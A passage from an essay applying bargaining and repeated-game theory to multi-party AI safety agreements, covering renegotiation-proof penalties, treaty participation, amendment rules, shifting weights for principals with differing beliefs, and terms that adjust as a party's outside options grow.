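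This gives a better penalty for a safety agreement in the compliance game. After North cheats, the default for the next year is that North complies and South does not, which gives North 0 and South 3. If both agree to comply instead, the total rises from 3 to 4. Splitting the gain of 1 equally gives North 0.5 and South 3.5, so North pays South 1.5 and both grids stay within the ceiling. South exceeds the ceiling only if they fail to agree. Cheating gains North an extra 1 now but loses it 1.5 next year, so the penalty deters cheating if δ is at least two thirds.

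Suppose that North is the tougher negotiator and takes 90% of any gain. It ends the penalty year with 0.9, so cheating costs it only 1.1 next year, worth 0.88 today if δ is 0.8, and North will cheat. At that discount factor, the even split of 2 each holds only if neither country would take more than three quarters of the gain when they renegotiate. To stop North from cheating, South would also have to give it at least 2.15 in ordinary years.

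*A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson, 2013) shows that contractual equilibria exist for every discount factor and that all of them give the players the same total payoff. For the players to do as well as possible when they agree, they generally have to do badly when they disagree. A grid needs a backup for safety, but one that leaves the players no worse off when negotiation fails could therefore weaken the penalties.

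### Consent without protection from pressure

Both definitions of renegotiation-proofness depend on whether every party would prefer a different future. Neither rules out renegotiation under pressure, because it leaves one side worse off.

The definitions also assume that the parties play the same game every year. Suppose North builds a better system, so that it can get 2.5 a year when both countries cheat, while South still gets 1. North now prefers permanent mutual cheating to the 2 it gets under the agreement, so the one-year penalty no longer deters it. If North can take payments, the two will bargain over the total of 4 from outside options of 2.5 and 1. The Nash bargaining solution gives North 2.75 and South 1.25. South accepts because 1.25 is better than 1, but it gets 0.75 a year less than under the original agreement, which was strongly renegotiation-proof when the countries signed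 it.

The same gap appears when the Authority closes its control room and the Operator demands 75 instead of 45. That change hurts the Authority, so a test for joint improvements would never flag it. Goldlücke and Kranz (2022), in *Reconciling Relational Contracting and Hold-up*, argue that the usual focus on efficient equilibria, even renegotiation-proof ones, misses plausible concerns about how today's actions change later bargaining positions. In their model, the parties negotiate repeatedly, so a party considering a long-term investment must think about the bargaining that will follow.

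Parties may prepare for that bargaining by making cheating more attractive to themselves. *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov, 2025) describes a model by Safronov and Strulovici in which two players always renegotiate back to cooperation as soon as they can. In games where only wasteful punishment can sustain cooperation, which excludes the compliance game, each player's payoff is proportional to what it could gain by deviating. If cooperation requires each player to make a costly contribution, a player who finds a cheaper way to contribute has less to gain by shirking, so it gets worse terms. An AI company in such an agreement might have a reason not to look for cheaper ways to meet the safety specification.

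## Is it harder to hold an agreement among many parties?

The one-year penalty between North and South worked because South gained by carrying it out. Suppose ten countries share a safety specification and one cheats. If the other nine punish it by no longer complying, they also hurt each other, so they may prefer to forgive. The economist Scott Barrett built a theory of environmental treaties around this problem.

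### Why only a few can punish

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, started from the fact that no third party can enforce such agreements, and concluded that they do little when many countries share the resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, gives a simpler version of the argument, in which identical countries each choose every year whether to comply. Compliance benefits everyone, including those who don't comply, but a country acting alone always does better by not complying. The countries are patient and can meet to renegotiate at any time.

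Suppose that complying costs a party 3 and gives 1 to every party, including itself. If all N parties comply, each gets N − 3, so they gain from cooperating only if there are more than three of them. Barrett extends the penalty from the two-country game to N parties, so that the cheater complies for one year while all the others stop. Each punisher gets 1 from the cheater's compliance but would get N − 3 by forgiving the cheater, so the others will punish only if N is 4 or less.

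| Number of parties | Each party's payoff if all comply | Each punisher's payoff in the penalty year | Do the others punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Yes, but they are indifferent |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 10 | 7 | 1 | No |
| 150 | 147 | 1 | No |

In general, for an agreement to hold, each party's net gain from full cooperation can't exceed the benefit it would get if a single party complied. Barrett gives an example in which complying costs 149 instead of 3. An agreement among 150 countries then holds, but each country gains only 1, because it receives 150 and complying costs it 149. He therefore concludes that nearly universal agreements survive only where cooperation adds little. Almost every country is a party to the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barrett's explanation is that a ban was worth so much to each industrial country that it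 would have acted alone.

He also finds that cheating may be a smaller problem than countries declining to sign. Suppose every country keeps its promises but is free not to sign. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out the usual test for a stable agreement: no member gains by leaving, and no outsider gains by joining. With ten countries and the same payoffs, four sign and get 1 each, while the six outsiders get 4 each. If a member left, the other three would gain nothing by complying, so they would stop and the leaver would lose its payoff of 1. An outsider that joined would get only 2.

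A clause that puts the treaty into force only if all ten ratify doesn't help, because everyone knows that nine countries would still gain 6 each by complying without the tenth. The Montreal Protocol discouraged countries from staying out by restricting trade with those that did. An AI agreement might similarly deny chips or cloud services to companies outside it, though Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends separate but linked treaties for individual greenhouse gases. The parties to a safety specification could split it similarly, so that a dispute over blackouts did not end their cooperation on cyberattacks.

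### Letting a few parties carry out the penalty

Barrett's limit depends on everyone joining in the punishment. *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) replaces the global treaty with two regional ones, so that only a cheater's own region punishes it. With the payoffs above, four parties can cooperate in each region, for a total of eight instead of four. In 2008 Camilla Bretteville Froyn and Jon Hovi showed that a single treaty can include every country if it limits how many may punish a cheater.

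In the ten-party example, suppose three parties stop complying for a year while the cheater and the other six comply. Each punisher gets 7, the same as if it forgave the cheater. The cheater gets 4 instead of 7, so it loses 3 the year after it gains 2 by cheating. This deters cheating if the discount factor is at least two thirds. The same three-party penalty would work among a hundred parties.

| In the penalty year | Cheater | Each punisher | Each other party | All ten together |
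|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone forgives and complies | 7 | – | 7 | 70 |
| Three parties stop complying | 4 | 7 | 4 | 49 |
| All nine others stop complying | −2 | 1 | – | 7 |

*Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) extends the result to countries that choose how much to cut their emissions. If the countries are patient enough, an efficient agreement among all of them can always be weakly renegotiation-proof.

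Under this penalty, each of the six bystanders loses 3 for an offence it did not commit. Barrett considered such penalties in an appendix and rejected them because he requires that no country except the cheater want to forgive. The penalty passes the weak definition because the three punishers would neither gain nor lose by dropping it. Barrett's test seems more realistic if the parties can pay each other, because the bystanders could then get the punishers to forgive with a very small payment.

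A milder penalty also lets the cheater gain more from the other players' contributions. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) studies games with a fixed end, in which players build up a stake that they collect if they cooperate throughout. In an eight-player game, contributions go into a pot that is multiplied by a factor λ and shared equally. If k players keep contributing after someone cheats, the cheater receives λk/8 each round without contributing. If λ is 4 and four players continue, the cheater receives 2 each round, so the final reward has to be larger to deter cheating.

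In a safety agreement, three parties exceeding the ceiling is better than nine, but a penalty that adds to the danger is still a poor one. The three could instead withhold electricity, data or computing power, though this would hurt them somewhat too. It would also avoid a weakness in the arithmetic, which gives every party's compliance the same value. If one reckless system could cause a disaster that crosses borders, three deliberate breaches might do far more harm than the table indicates.

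The climate literature suggests another way to sustain wide agreements. *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries* assumes that a country considering whether to leave predicts how the remaining members will regroup. Under this assumption, much larger coalitions hold than under the usual test, and they withstand renegotiation. It is unclear whether governments look that far ahead.

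### What recent models of AI agreements include

Barrett's starting point may not describe AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to race only if the other races. Parties in a trust dilemma will comply without penalties as long as they believe the others will comply. That belief is also harder to sustain with more parties. If each of ten parties is independently 95% likely to comply, the chance that all of them do is about 60%. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) instead treats competition between companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Both may be right, since a company can lose its market long before anyone's survival is at stake.

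*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries that enter voluntarily, pay for monitoring and can advance in secret. The pause can last while each country's gain from cooperating covers the cost of enough monitoring to deter a secret breakout. As computing power grows, a secret project takes less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In one example, the pause can hold until month 18.9. The model includes only two countries, and a third would add another set of secret projects to watch.

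*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models many competing labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on research. In its calibration, racing leads to a catastrophe with a probability of 75.0%. Making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers this to 53.6%, and having all labs adopt the research share that maximises their joint payoff lowers it to 4.1%. Removing competition for the prize closes over 90% of the gap between racing and coordination. Adding labs strengthens each one's incentive to race. These figures depend on the calibration, which assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, so the differences between scenarios are more informative than the levels. The paper also argues that the 2026 White House accord will not slow the race, because it sets no penalties and leaves each lab free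 to choose its research share.

Small deals may be easier to reach than a general one. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) considers deals between any two of N developers. It finds that such deals are currently unprofitable, because each pair must agree on how to share intellectual property, write a contract without revealing secrets and set up its own verification. Partners are easier to find and violations easier to see when there are few labs, but each pair must still do this work. Covering every pair would take 3 deals among three labs and 45 among ten.

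None of these models covers how many parties would sign a common specification and stay in it. Barrett's limit of four is therefore a warning from another field, and it comes from payoffs chosen for simplicity.

### Who has to agree to an amendment

An agreement will need patches even if nobody cheats on it. The following example applies the Nash bargaining solution to invented numbers and is not a published result. Suppose five parties share a specification and a patch would bring them 30 in total, or 6 each if divided equally.

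If every party must consent, each can block the patch. Suppose four have agreed and the fifth holds out. The fifth then bargains with the other four as a group over the whole 30, and the Nash solution gives it 15, leaving 3.75 for each of the others. Every party would like to be last, so nobody hurries to sign. If each insists on even 7, the demands total 35 and the patch fails, although it would have helped them all. An urgent safety fix could wait while the parties argue over who should be paid for accepting it.

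Under majority rule, three parties can pass the patch without the other two, but they can also hold up those two by passing a patch that harms them. Suppose each of the two has spent 10 on closing its control room and receives 30 a year under the agreement. Each could once have had 20 a year outside the agreement but can now get only 10. The majority can loosen the ceiling until the two receive barely more than 10 each, and they will still stay. The majority then gains almost 40 a year in total.

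Requiring four votes out of five protects any two parties that vote together, but not one party alone. Requiring unanimity for changes to the blackout ceiling but only a majority for patches to the world model would be easy to abuse, because a patch can loosen the ceiling without changing its number. It might be better to let the majority amend anything, provided that it reimburses the sunk costs of any party that the amendment leaves worse off, as reliance damages do after a breakdown.

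*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, avoids dozens of vetoes by giving decisions to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. A proposed change fails unless the two reach consensus. This leaves fewer parties to win over, but each is large enough to demand a lot for its consent. Other countries would initially have no seat on the council, which sets the coalition's overall policy, so they would be in the position of the outvoted pair.

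Renegotiation can undo the payments that hold a climate agreement together. *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations* finds that the best rule for payments between countries under a fixed treaty is no longer best if they will renegotiate it. The payments must then keep every country from changing its membership at each stage.

Renegotiation can also help. Harstad (2010) models countries that invest in technology over time and finds that renegotiation leads to the efficient outcome. A treaty that starts out stricter than the countries will eventually want gives them a reason to invest, and they can relax it by consent later. This works only if the strict terms stay in force until everyone agrees to change them. If a majority could relax them alone, countries that had invested would lose that protection.

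### Side deals and outsiders

Two parties may also make a deal that benefits them and harms the rest. In the ten-party example, suppose that two countries inspect each other's grids and the other eight rely on their reports. If the two agree to overlook each other's breaches, each saves 3 by not complying and loses the 2 it gained from the pair's compliance, for a net gain of 1. The other eight lose 2 each. As with renegotiation under pressure, the usual tests of renegotiation-proofness do not detect this. Barrett mentions a stricter condition, under which no group of countries could profit by deviating together, but leaves it out because it is difficult to apply to repeated games. A simpler safeguard would be to use inspectors from outside the pair, or to send every verifier's results to all the parties.

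A side deal can also protect a party from its penalty. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models the sanctions on Russia as a game between the countries that capped the price of its oil, Russia, and a bystander representing India and China. The outcome that best fits the data is an alliance between Russia and the bystander, which halves Russia's loss. The paper argues that the sanctioning countries could have hurt Russia more by making the bystander a better offer. In a ten-party safety agreement where only three parties punish, the cheater can approach the other six, and one of them might sell it the chips that the three withhold.

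Sometimes the harm falls on people who had no say in the agreement. The joint optimum in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* leaves out consumers and any losses beyond what the labs have at stake. An agreement among labs could therefore be much safer than a race and still accept more risk than the public would.

Competition law protects outsiders from a different harm: companies agreeing to supply less. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks, but that labs may avoid them for fear of American antitrust scrutiny. According to an article in Lawfare, a court would treat a coordinated pause as automatically illegal if it saw the pause as a restriction on output. The article discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose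 model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and the others pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves, so labs have a reason to keep their promises to each other weak.

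## Do bargained terms stay acceptable as beliefs change?

A party can become dissatisfied with an agreement even if everyone keeps their promises and nobody gains leverage. The Operator may have signed because it expected mild winters, and the Authority because it expected severe ones. After a few winters, one of them will have been wrong and may no longer find the terms acceptable.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, studied a machine that acts for several principals (people, companies or states) with different beliefs. A policy for the machine is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, with each judging by its own beliefs. Critch and Russell found that such a policy must give more weight over time to the goals of the principal whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed.

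### Why fixed weights fall short

John Harsanyi had shown that if the principals share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. The principals bargain over the weights once, and the machine keeps to them. For principals whose beliefs differ, Critch and Russell proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, after any sequence of observations o, the machine picks the action that maximises

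w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂]

P₁(o) is the probability that the first principal's original beliefs assigned to those observations, given the machine's earlier actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility this principal now expects from the action, based on its own beliefs. The second principal's terms are defined the same way, and the theorem extends to more than two principals. If all principals hold the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

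Critch and Russell illustrate this with an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will either cut a cake in half for them to share or give all of it to one of them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

If the robot splits the cake between Alice and Bob, each gets 20. If they in effect bet on its colour, with the whole cake going to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each is 90% sure of winning and expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

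The formula leads to the same plan. Alice's expected utility is 0.9 times her utility if the cake is red plus 0.1 times her utility if it is green, and for Bob the two probabilities are swapped. With equal starting weights, the robot that sees a red cake should therefore maximise 0.9 of Alice's utility plus 0.1 of Bob's. Giving Alice everything scores 27, sharing scores 20 and giving Bob everything scores 3.

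A robot with fixed weights can't make this bet. Whatever the cake's colour, it gives the whole cake to Alice or Bob if that person's weight is above two thirds, and otherwise shares it between them. Critch and Russell show that every fixed-weight policy leaves at least one of the two expecting less than 27. The bet is worth making only if the disagreement is strong enough. If Alice and Bob were each 60% sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, and they would do better to share.

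Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, that the weights on the parties' goals change by the same arithmetic as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs given evidence. A good forecaster's goals therefore count for more, even though accurate forecasts are no evidence that those goals are better.

Small differences in belief can have large effects over a long agreement. Suppose the Operator expects a serious disturbance on the grid in 10% of months and the Authority expects one in 20%. They start with equal weights, and a disturbance happens once every ten months.

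| Months | Disturbances | Operator's weight | Authority's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 59% | 41% |
| 30 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 60 | 6 | 90% | 10% |
| 120 | 12 | 99% | 1% |

The Authority overestimated a risk by a factor of two, a modest error for rare events, yet after ten years the AI would almost ignore what the Authority wants. The Authority agreed to these terms at the start because it expected the weights to move in its favor.

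### When the loser asks for a new bargain

Suppose the cake is red and Bob gets nothing. If the two bargain again from outside options of zero, the Nash bargaining solution is to share it. If they had known beforehand that they would bargain again, the bet would have been worthless, and each would have expected 20 instead of 27.

Bob cannot get Alice to agree to reopen the bet, because it is still efficient after the colour is known, so any slice he gained would leave her worse off. He needs some way to put pressure on her, and whether he has one depends on what happens to the cake while they argue. The table below, which is not a published result, applies the Nash solution to three possible defaults. It assumes that Bob gets nothing if the talks fail, and that the positions are reversed if the cake is green.

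| What Alice gets if talks fail | New bargain (Alice, Bob) | What each expected before seeing the cake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 25, 10 | 23.5 |
| 30 | 30, 0 | 27 |

In the middle row, Alice and Bob toss a coin between sharing the cake and giving it all to Alice. In the last row, the robot carries out the signed plan unless both agree to change it, so Bob has nothing to bargain with. Parties who want to use a safety specification to bet on the future should therefore make the signed terms the default during disputes. Whether software could enforce that default against the loser is a separate question.

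Differing beliefs create a further problem in the grid example. Suppose the Operator puts the chance of a severe winter at 20% and the Authority puts it at 80%. They agree on a loose ceiling after a mild winter, which gives the Operator 70 of the 100, and a tight one after a severe winter, which gives it 20. By their own estimates, each expects to net 60 instead of 45. If outside options stayed at 20, even the loser would have no reason to leave. But once the Authority has closed its control room, the Operator can get 60 elsewhere and the Authority only 10. The Operator can then threaten to leave after a severe winter, but the Authority cannot do the same after a mild one. The Authority would be unwise to accept this bet, because only the Authority is bound by it.

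### Should the parties bet at all?

Critch and Russell allow such bets because the bets make a shared system more attractive. If two nations cannot agree on a policy for a joint AI system, each may build its own and race the other. An extra 7 for each side might be enough to persuade them to sign a deal.

Gains of this kind can be illusory, however. In the winter bet, the Operator and the Authority each expect to net 60 only because at least one of them is wrong. The bet creates no value, since the total is 100 either way. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler made this objection with the example of two men who agree to a duel because each is confident of winning. They argued that a group must respect its members' unanimous preferences only when the members also agree on the probabilities. The objection is stronger for a safety agreement because other people bear part of the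 loss. If the Authority loses its bet, the public gets a looser blackout ceiling for a reason unrelated to how much harm blackouts do.

The theorem also assumes that the principals know one another's beliefs and have finished learning from them. Critch calls this unrealistic if Bob has observed things that Alice has not. Alice should then treat Bob's opinion as evidence, and she might accept a lower weight in exchange for his data. An Authority that finds the Operator much less worried about ice storms should first ask what the Operator knows.

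Principals may also misreport their beliefs. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and accepts the beliefs that Alice and Bob report. If Alice says she is only 50% sure that the cake will be red, the formula still gives her all of a red cake, because Bob thought red so unlikely. If the cake is green, Bob's weight rises only to 64%, below the two thirds he needs to get the whole cake, so the robot shares it. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 29 instead of 27, while Bob expects 18, less than if they had agreed to share. Critch lists this kind of manipulation as an unsolved problem. In a safety agreement, a party that runs the sensors could also influence the observations that settle the bet.

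### Bargaining before or after the news

Bargains can change with time even if everyone holds the same beliefs. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish between judging prospects *ex ante*, before uncertainty is resolved, and *ex post*, afterward. The Nash solution can differ between the two.

Suppose both parties think next year is equally likely to be stormy or calm. In a stormy year, a tight ceiling is worth a lot to the Authority, and each unit of gain the Operator gives up yields 3 for the Authority. The possible gains range from 20 for the Operator and none for the Authority to 60 for the Authority and none for the Operator. In a calm year, the positions are reversed.

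| When they bargain | Stormy year (Operator, Authority) | Calm year (Operator, Authority) | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the year is known | 0, 60 | 60, 0 | 30 |
| After the year is known | 10, 30 | 30, 10 | 20 |

Before the year is known, the Nash solution gives each party everything in the year when that party values the ceiling most. Once the year is known, it gives the other party a share too. The solution is therefore time inconsistent, because applying the same rule again later produces a different plan.

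Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, identified the rules that avoid this. Myerson proved that if a rule is Pareto-optimal, and its answer to an uncertain problem is always the average of its answers to the problems that might arise, then it must be utilitarian, meaning it maximises a weighted sum of utilities. In the example, adding up the gains favours the Authority in a stormy year and the Operator in a calm one, no matter when the parties do the sum.

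A weaker condition requires only that nobody expects to lose by bargaining early. The egalitarian rule, which equalises gains, also satisfies this condition along with Pareto optimality and Nash's condition on removing unchosen options. The Nash solution fails even this weaker condition. Suppose a new sensor is equally likely to bring a gain of 40 that only the Authority can enjoy or a gain of 40 that the parties can divide. If they bargain before they know which, the Nash solution gives the Operator all of the divisible 40, so each averages 20. If they wait, they split the divisible 40 equally and the Authority averages 30, so it has a reason to delay bargaining.

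Utilitarian rules can leave a party with nothing, and they need a common scale to compare a company's gains with a public body's. They also don't solve the cake problem, because the option with the higher total can change once Alice and Bob see the cake. Beforehand, betting gives a total of 54 and sharing gives 40. If they then see that the cake is red, sharing still gives 40 but keeping to the bet gives 30. Myerson's result removes this inconsistency only if the parties' beliefs agree.

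Relative utilitarianism puts the parties' gains on a common scale by dividing each party's gain by the largest gain that party could get, then adds up the results. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (Baris, 2018) shows that this rule is efficient *ex ante* when the parties face a lottery over future bargaining problems, unlike the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain.

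The outcome depends on when the parties set the scales for their gains. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, recommend basing the scales on the options currently available when parties bargain, because fairness depends on what the parties can achieve. For policymakers who face a series of decisions, they recommend basing the scales on every option that could arise, because this keeps the decisions consistent. In the example above, rescaling every year gives every efficient split a score of exactly 1, so the rule cannot choose among them. If both parties' gains are always divided by 60, the rule picks the original plan. A shared specification is both a bargain and a series of decisions, so its parties might bargain over the scales once and then leave them fixed.

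### A rule that would toss the coin again

Peitler and Schlag also prove that neither the Nash solution nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can come from a single group preference that satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility. They describe the result as well known. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, explains it with an arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to one of two people. Both solutions recommend tossing a coin. But an arbitrator who follows the axioms values the toss at the average of the two outcomes, so they cannot prefer it to both.

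The same difficulty could arise if a power shortage meant that one of two districts had to go dark. A group following the Nash solution would toss a coin. The losing district could then point out that the group again faced a choice between two unequal outcomes, for which the Nash solution is a coin toss. The group would have no grounds within the rule for refusing to toss again.

*When Fair Isn't Fair*, by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which participants most often chose the option that was fair before the uncertainty was resolved, then switched to the one that was fair afterwards. They may have been time-inconsistent, or they may have been following moral rules that do not depend only on outcomes.

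Peitler thinks the coin is less appealing than it looks. People may like it because they value being treated alike, because it breaks ties, or because it restrains a biased arbitrator, and a rational group can take all of these into account. He notes that the American Arbitration Association reports deciding clearly for one side in more than 94.5% of cases. A simpler remedy for a safety agreement is to decide in advance that the first toss is final.

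### Agreeing in stages

Parties may also want to settle one issue at a time, as when the Authority hands over the grid district by district. Under some bargaining rules, the order then affects the result. Suppose a pilot in a few districts can bring gains of up to 15 for the Operator and 5 for the Authority, and neither can compensate the other at that stage. The full rollout brings a total gain of 50 that they can divide freely.

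| | After the pilot (Operator, Authority) | After the rollout (Operator, Authority) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution, one bargain | – | 25, 25 |
| Nash solution, in two stages | 15, 5 | 30, 20 |
| Equal gains, in two stages | 5, 5 | 25, 25 |

Under the Nash solution, the Operator's lead in the pilot becomes the starting point for the next round. The Operator would then press for a pilot that suits it, and the Authority would resist.

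In 1977 Ehud Kalai characterised the rules that avoid this, known as proportional solutions, which divide gains over the outside options in a fixed ratio. The best-known is the egalitarian solution, which Saglam describes as picking the highest point at which everyone's utility is equal. Kalai's central condition, step-by-step negotiation, requires that if the parties first settle a smaller problem and use the result as the starting point for the larger one, they end up where a single bargain would have taken them. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* shows that a weaker version of the condition is enough if small changes in what is feasible cause only small changes in the result.

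*Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* shows that under these rules the parties can commit to an interim deal that benefits everyone without affecting the final outcome. So parties who don't yet know what the AI will make possible could sign a modest specification now and wait to learn more.

This consistency requires the Operator to give up 10 of its possible gains in the pilot to keep the two sides level, as the last row of the table shows. Proportional rules also require the parties to compare their gains directly, while Nash's rule does not.

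In *Bargaining with an agenda*, O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004) fix the order of the issues in advance and require only that if the parties restart the bargaining from any interim agreement, they continue along the same path. With a few standard conditions, this gives a unique solution, which at each moment divides the new gains according to the rate at which the parties can currently trade utility with each other. Applying the Nash solution in ever smaller steps, with each agreement as the starting point for the next, leads to the same path. In the grid example, where the parties can transfer value one for one, each would get half of every increase.

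A specification comes close to this if the parties amend it in small steps and keep the current version in force until they agree on the next. However, the solution takes the agenda as given, so the parties can still fight over which issue comes first.

### Paying each party at the right time

In 1976 Alain Haurie showed that a Nash bargain struck at the start of a game may not be the Nash bargain later, even if everyone has followed the plan. Leon Petrosyan and his colleagues proposed another remedy, which is to keep the plan but change when the parties are paid. At every date, what each party is still due to receive should equal what the bargaining solution would give it if the parties bargained again from that date.

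Suppose the grid agreement lasts two years and earns 50 each year, and the parties can reopen it only at the start of the second year. Over the whole agreement, the original bargain gives the Operator 45 and the Authority 55, which includes the 10 for closing the control room. By the second year, the Operator could get 30 elsewhere and the Authority only 5. A new bargain over that year's earnings would split the surplus of 15 equally, giving the Operator 37.5 and the Authority 12.5.

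| Schedule | Year 1 (Operator, Authority) | Year 2 (Operator, Authority) | Can the Operator gain by reopening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even payments | 22.5, 27.5 | 22.5, 27.5 | Yes, by 15 |
| Petrosyan's approach | 7.5, 42.5 | 37.5, 12.5 | No |

Both schedules give the same totals. Under the second, the Authority collects most of its share while it can still defend that share, much as it would with an advance payment.

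The schedule would be less attractive if the parties compensated each other by adjusting the blackout ceiling. The ceiling would be strict in the first year and loose in the second, when the Authority had already given up its control room. Paying in money would avoid this. The schedule also relies on a forecast of both parties' outside options. If the Operator's prospects improved more than expected, it would have a reason to reopen the deal. And the schedule cannot work for a bet like Alice and Bob's, because nobody knows in advance which of them will lose. They would need something like a deposit from each side.

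### Parties with different patience

Differences in patience can also make a group's choices inconsistent over time. In 2015, Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that if members of a group discount the future at different rates, any non-dictatorial way of combining their preferences that respects unanimity must be time inconsistent.

Suppose one party values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff now, the other values it at 0.5, and the group averages their valuations. The group would take 10 now over 14 in a year, because it values the 14 at only 9.8. But today it would also choose 14 in two years over 10 in one year, because it values the 14 at 7.42 and the 10 at 7. Once the year has passed, it will change its mind and take the 10. A group like this might plan every year to spend money on grid maintenance the following year and keep postponing it.

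Critch and Russell's approach suggests a remedy, which is to fix the weights on today's valuations and let them shift with time. After five years the patient party would have 95% of the weight, so the impatient party would have to accept losing almost all its influence. In a related 2023 result, Silviu Pitis proved that an AI system can consistently serve principals with different time preferences only if its rewards depend on history and not just on the current state.

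### What the specification should record

If the right terms depend on history, someone has to keep a record of it. No published standard covers this record-keeping, so the rest of this section is inference.

In the winter example, someone who joins the Authority a few years later could think that a sudden loosening of the blackout ceiling resulted from hold-up. The version log should therefore show what the parties expected when they signed. An entry might state that the Operator put the chance of a severe winter at 20% and the Authority put it at 80%, that each had seen the other's forecast and data, and that a named weather service would decide which kind of winter it had been. It should also give the ceiling for each outcome, the starting weights and the terms that apply during a dispute. If the agreement uses scales, a payment schedule or a fixed order of issues, the log should include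 the assumptions behind those too.

Critch and Russell suggest that making the bets explicit could help parties design contracts that are more attractive to both, as long as they remain willing to uphold the contracts once the bets are settled. A clear record could also make the contracts less attractive, since it would show the public what their officials had gambled away. But if parties would be embarrassed to put a bet on public safety in writing, they probably should not make it.

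A record also prevents one side from using the same evidence twice to win better terms. After a mild winter, the Operator is entitled to the looser ceiling it won in the bet. It may then argue that the winter shows the grid to be safer than everyone thought, so the ceiling should be loosened again. The parties should use the new weather data to improve the world model, and that may change how the AI runs the grid. But the bet has already loosened the ceiling because of that winter, and without a log entry the Authority's new staff could not prove it.

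## How must terms change to keep a party whose capabilities grow?

A good record shows why the Operator accepted the present ceiling, but it gives the Operator no reason to stay once it can do better elsewhere. Its outside option rises from 20 to 60 when the control room closes, and an AI company's options may keep rising as its systems improve. Economists have worked out how an agreement can adjust when neither side can bind itself to stay, mostly by studying wages and how poor villagers insure one another. Applying their results to AI is again an inference.

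### The condition for staying

At every date at which a party could leave, staying has to be worth at least as much to it as leaving. This is the participation constraint, and it has the same form as the host government's condition in Thomas and Worrall's 1994 investment model:

x + δV ≥ O

Here x is what the party receives this year, δV is the discounted value of its future in the agreement, and O is the value of leaving now, including all later years. Each party's constraint must hold at every date, whatever has happened by then. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) adds a penalty for breaking the deal, such as disgrace in the village, which lowers the value of leaving.

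Suppose the agreement pays the Operator 45 a year indefinitely and δ is 0.8. Staying is then worth 225. If leaving would bring 60 this year but only 20 a year afterwards, leaving is worth 140, so the Operator stays on the old terms. If leaving would bring 60 every year, it is worth 300, so the Operator leaves unless its annual payment rises to 60. A brief increase in the Operator's leverage therefore need not lead to renegotiation, as long as the Operator cannot leave and come back a year later.

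### Moving the terms as little as possible

*Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) studies a long-term contract between a firm and a worker, either of whom can leave at any time and trade at a fluctuating market wage. The worker dislikes risk and the firm does not mind it, so if both could commit, the firm would pay a steady wage. Since they can't, the contract wage must stay within a range where both prefer to remain, and that range changes with the market wage. The best contract keeps the wage unchanged while it lies inside the current range and otherwise moves it to the nearest edge.

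In the grid example, the old terms give the Operator 45. Once the Operator's outside option is 60 and the Authority's is 10, both will stay for any Operator share from 60 to 90. The smallest change that keeps both gives the Operator 60 and the Authority 40, the same split as under Sutton's rule. The Authority nets 30, so it signs at the outset, whereas it refused when it expected a new Nash bargain.

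The table below keeps the Authority's outside option at 10 after the closure and varies the Operator's.

| Operator's outside option | Operator's share, least change | Authority's net, least change | Operator's share, new Nash bargain | Authority's net, new Nash bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 45 | 65 | 25 |
| 60 | 60 | 30 | 75 | 15 |
| 70 | 70 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| 80 | 80 | 10 | 85 | 5 |
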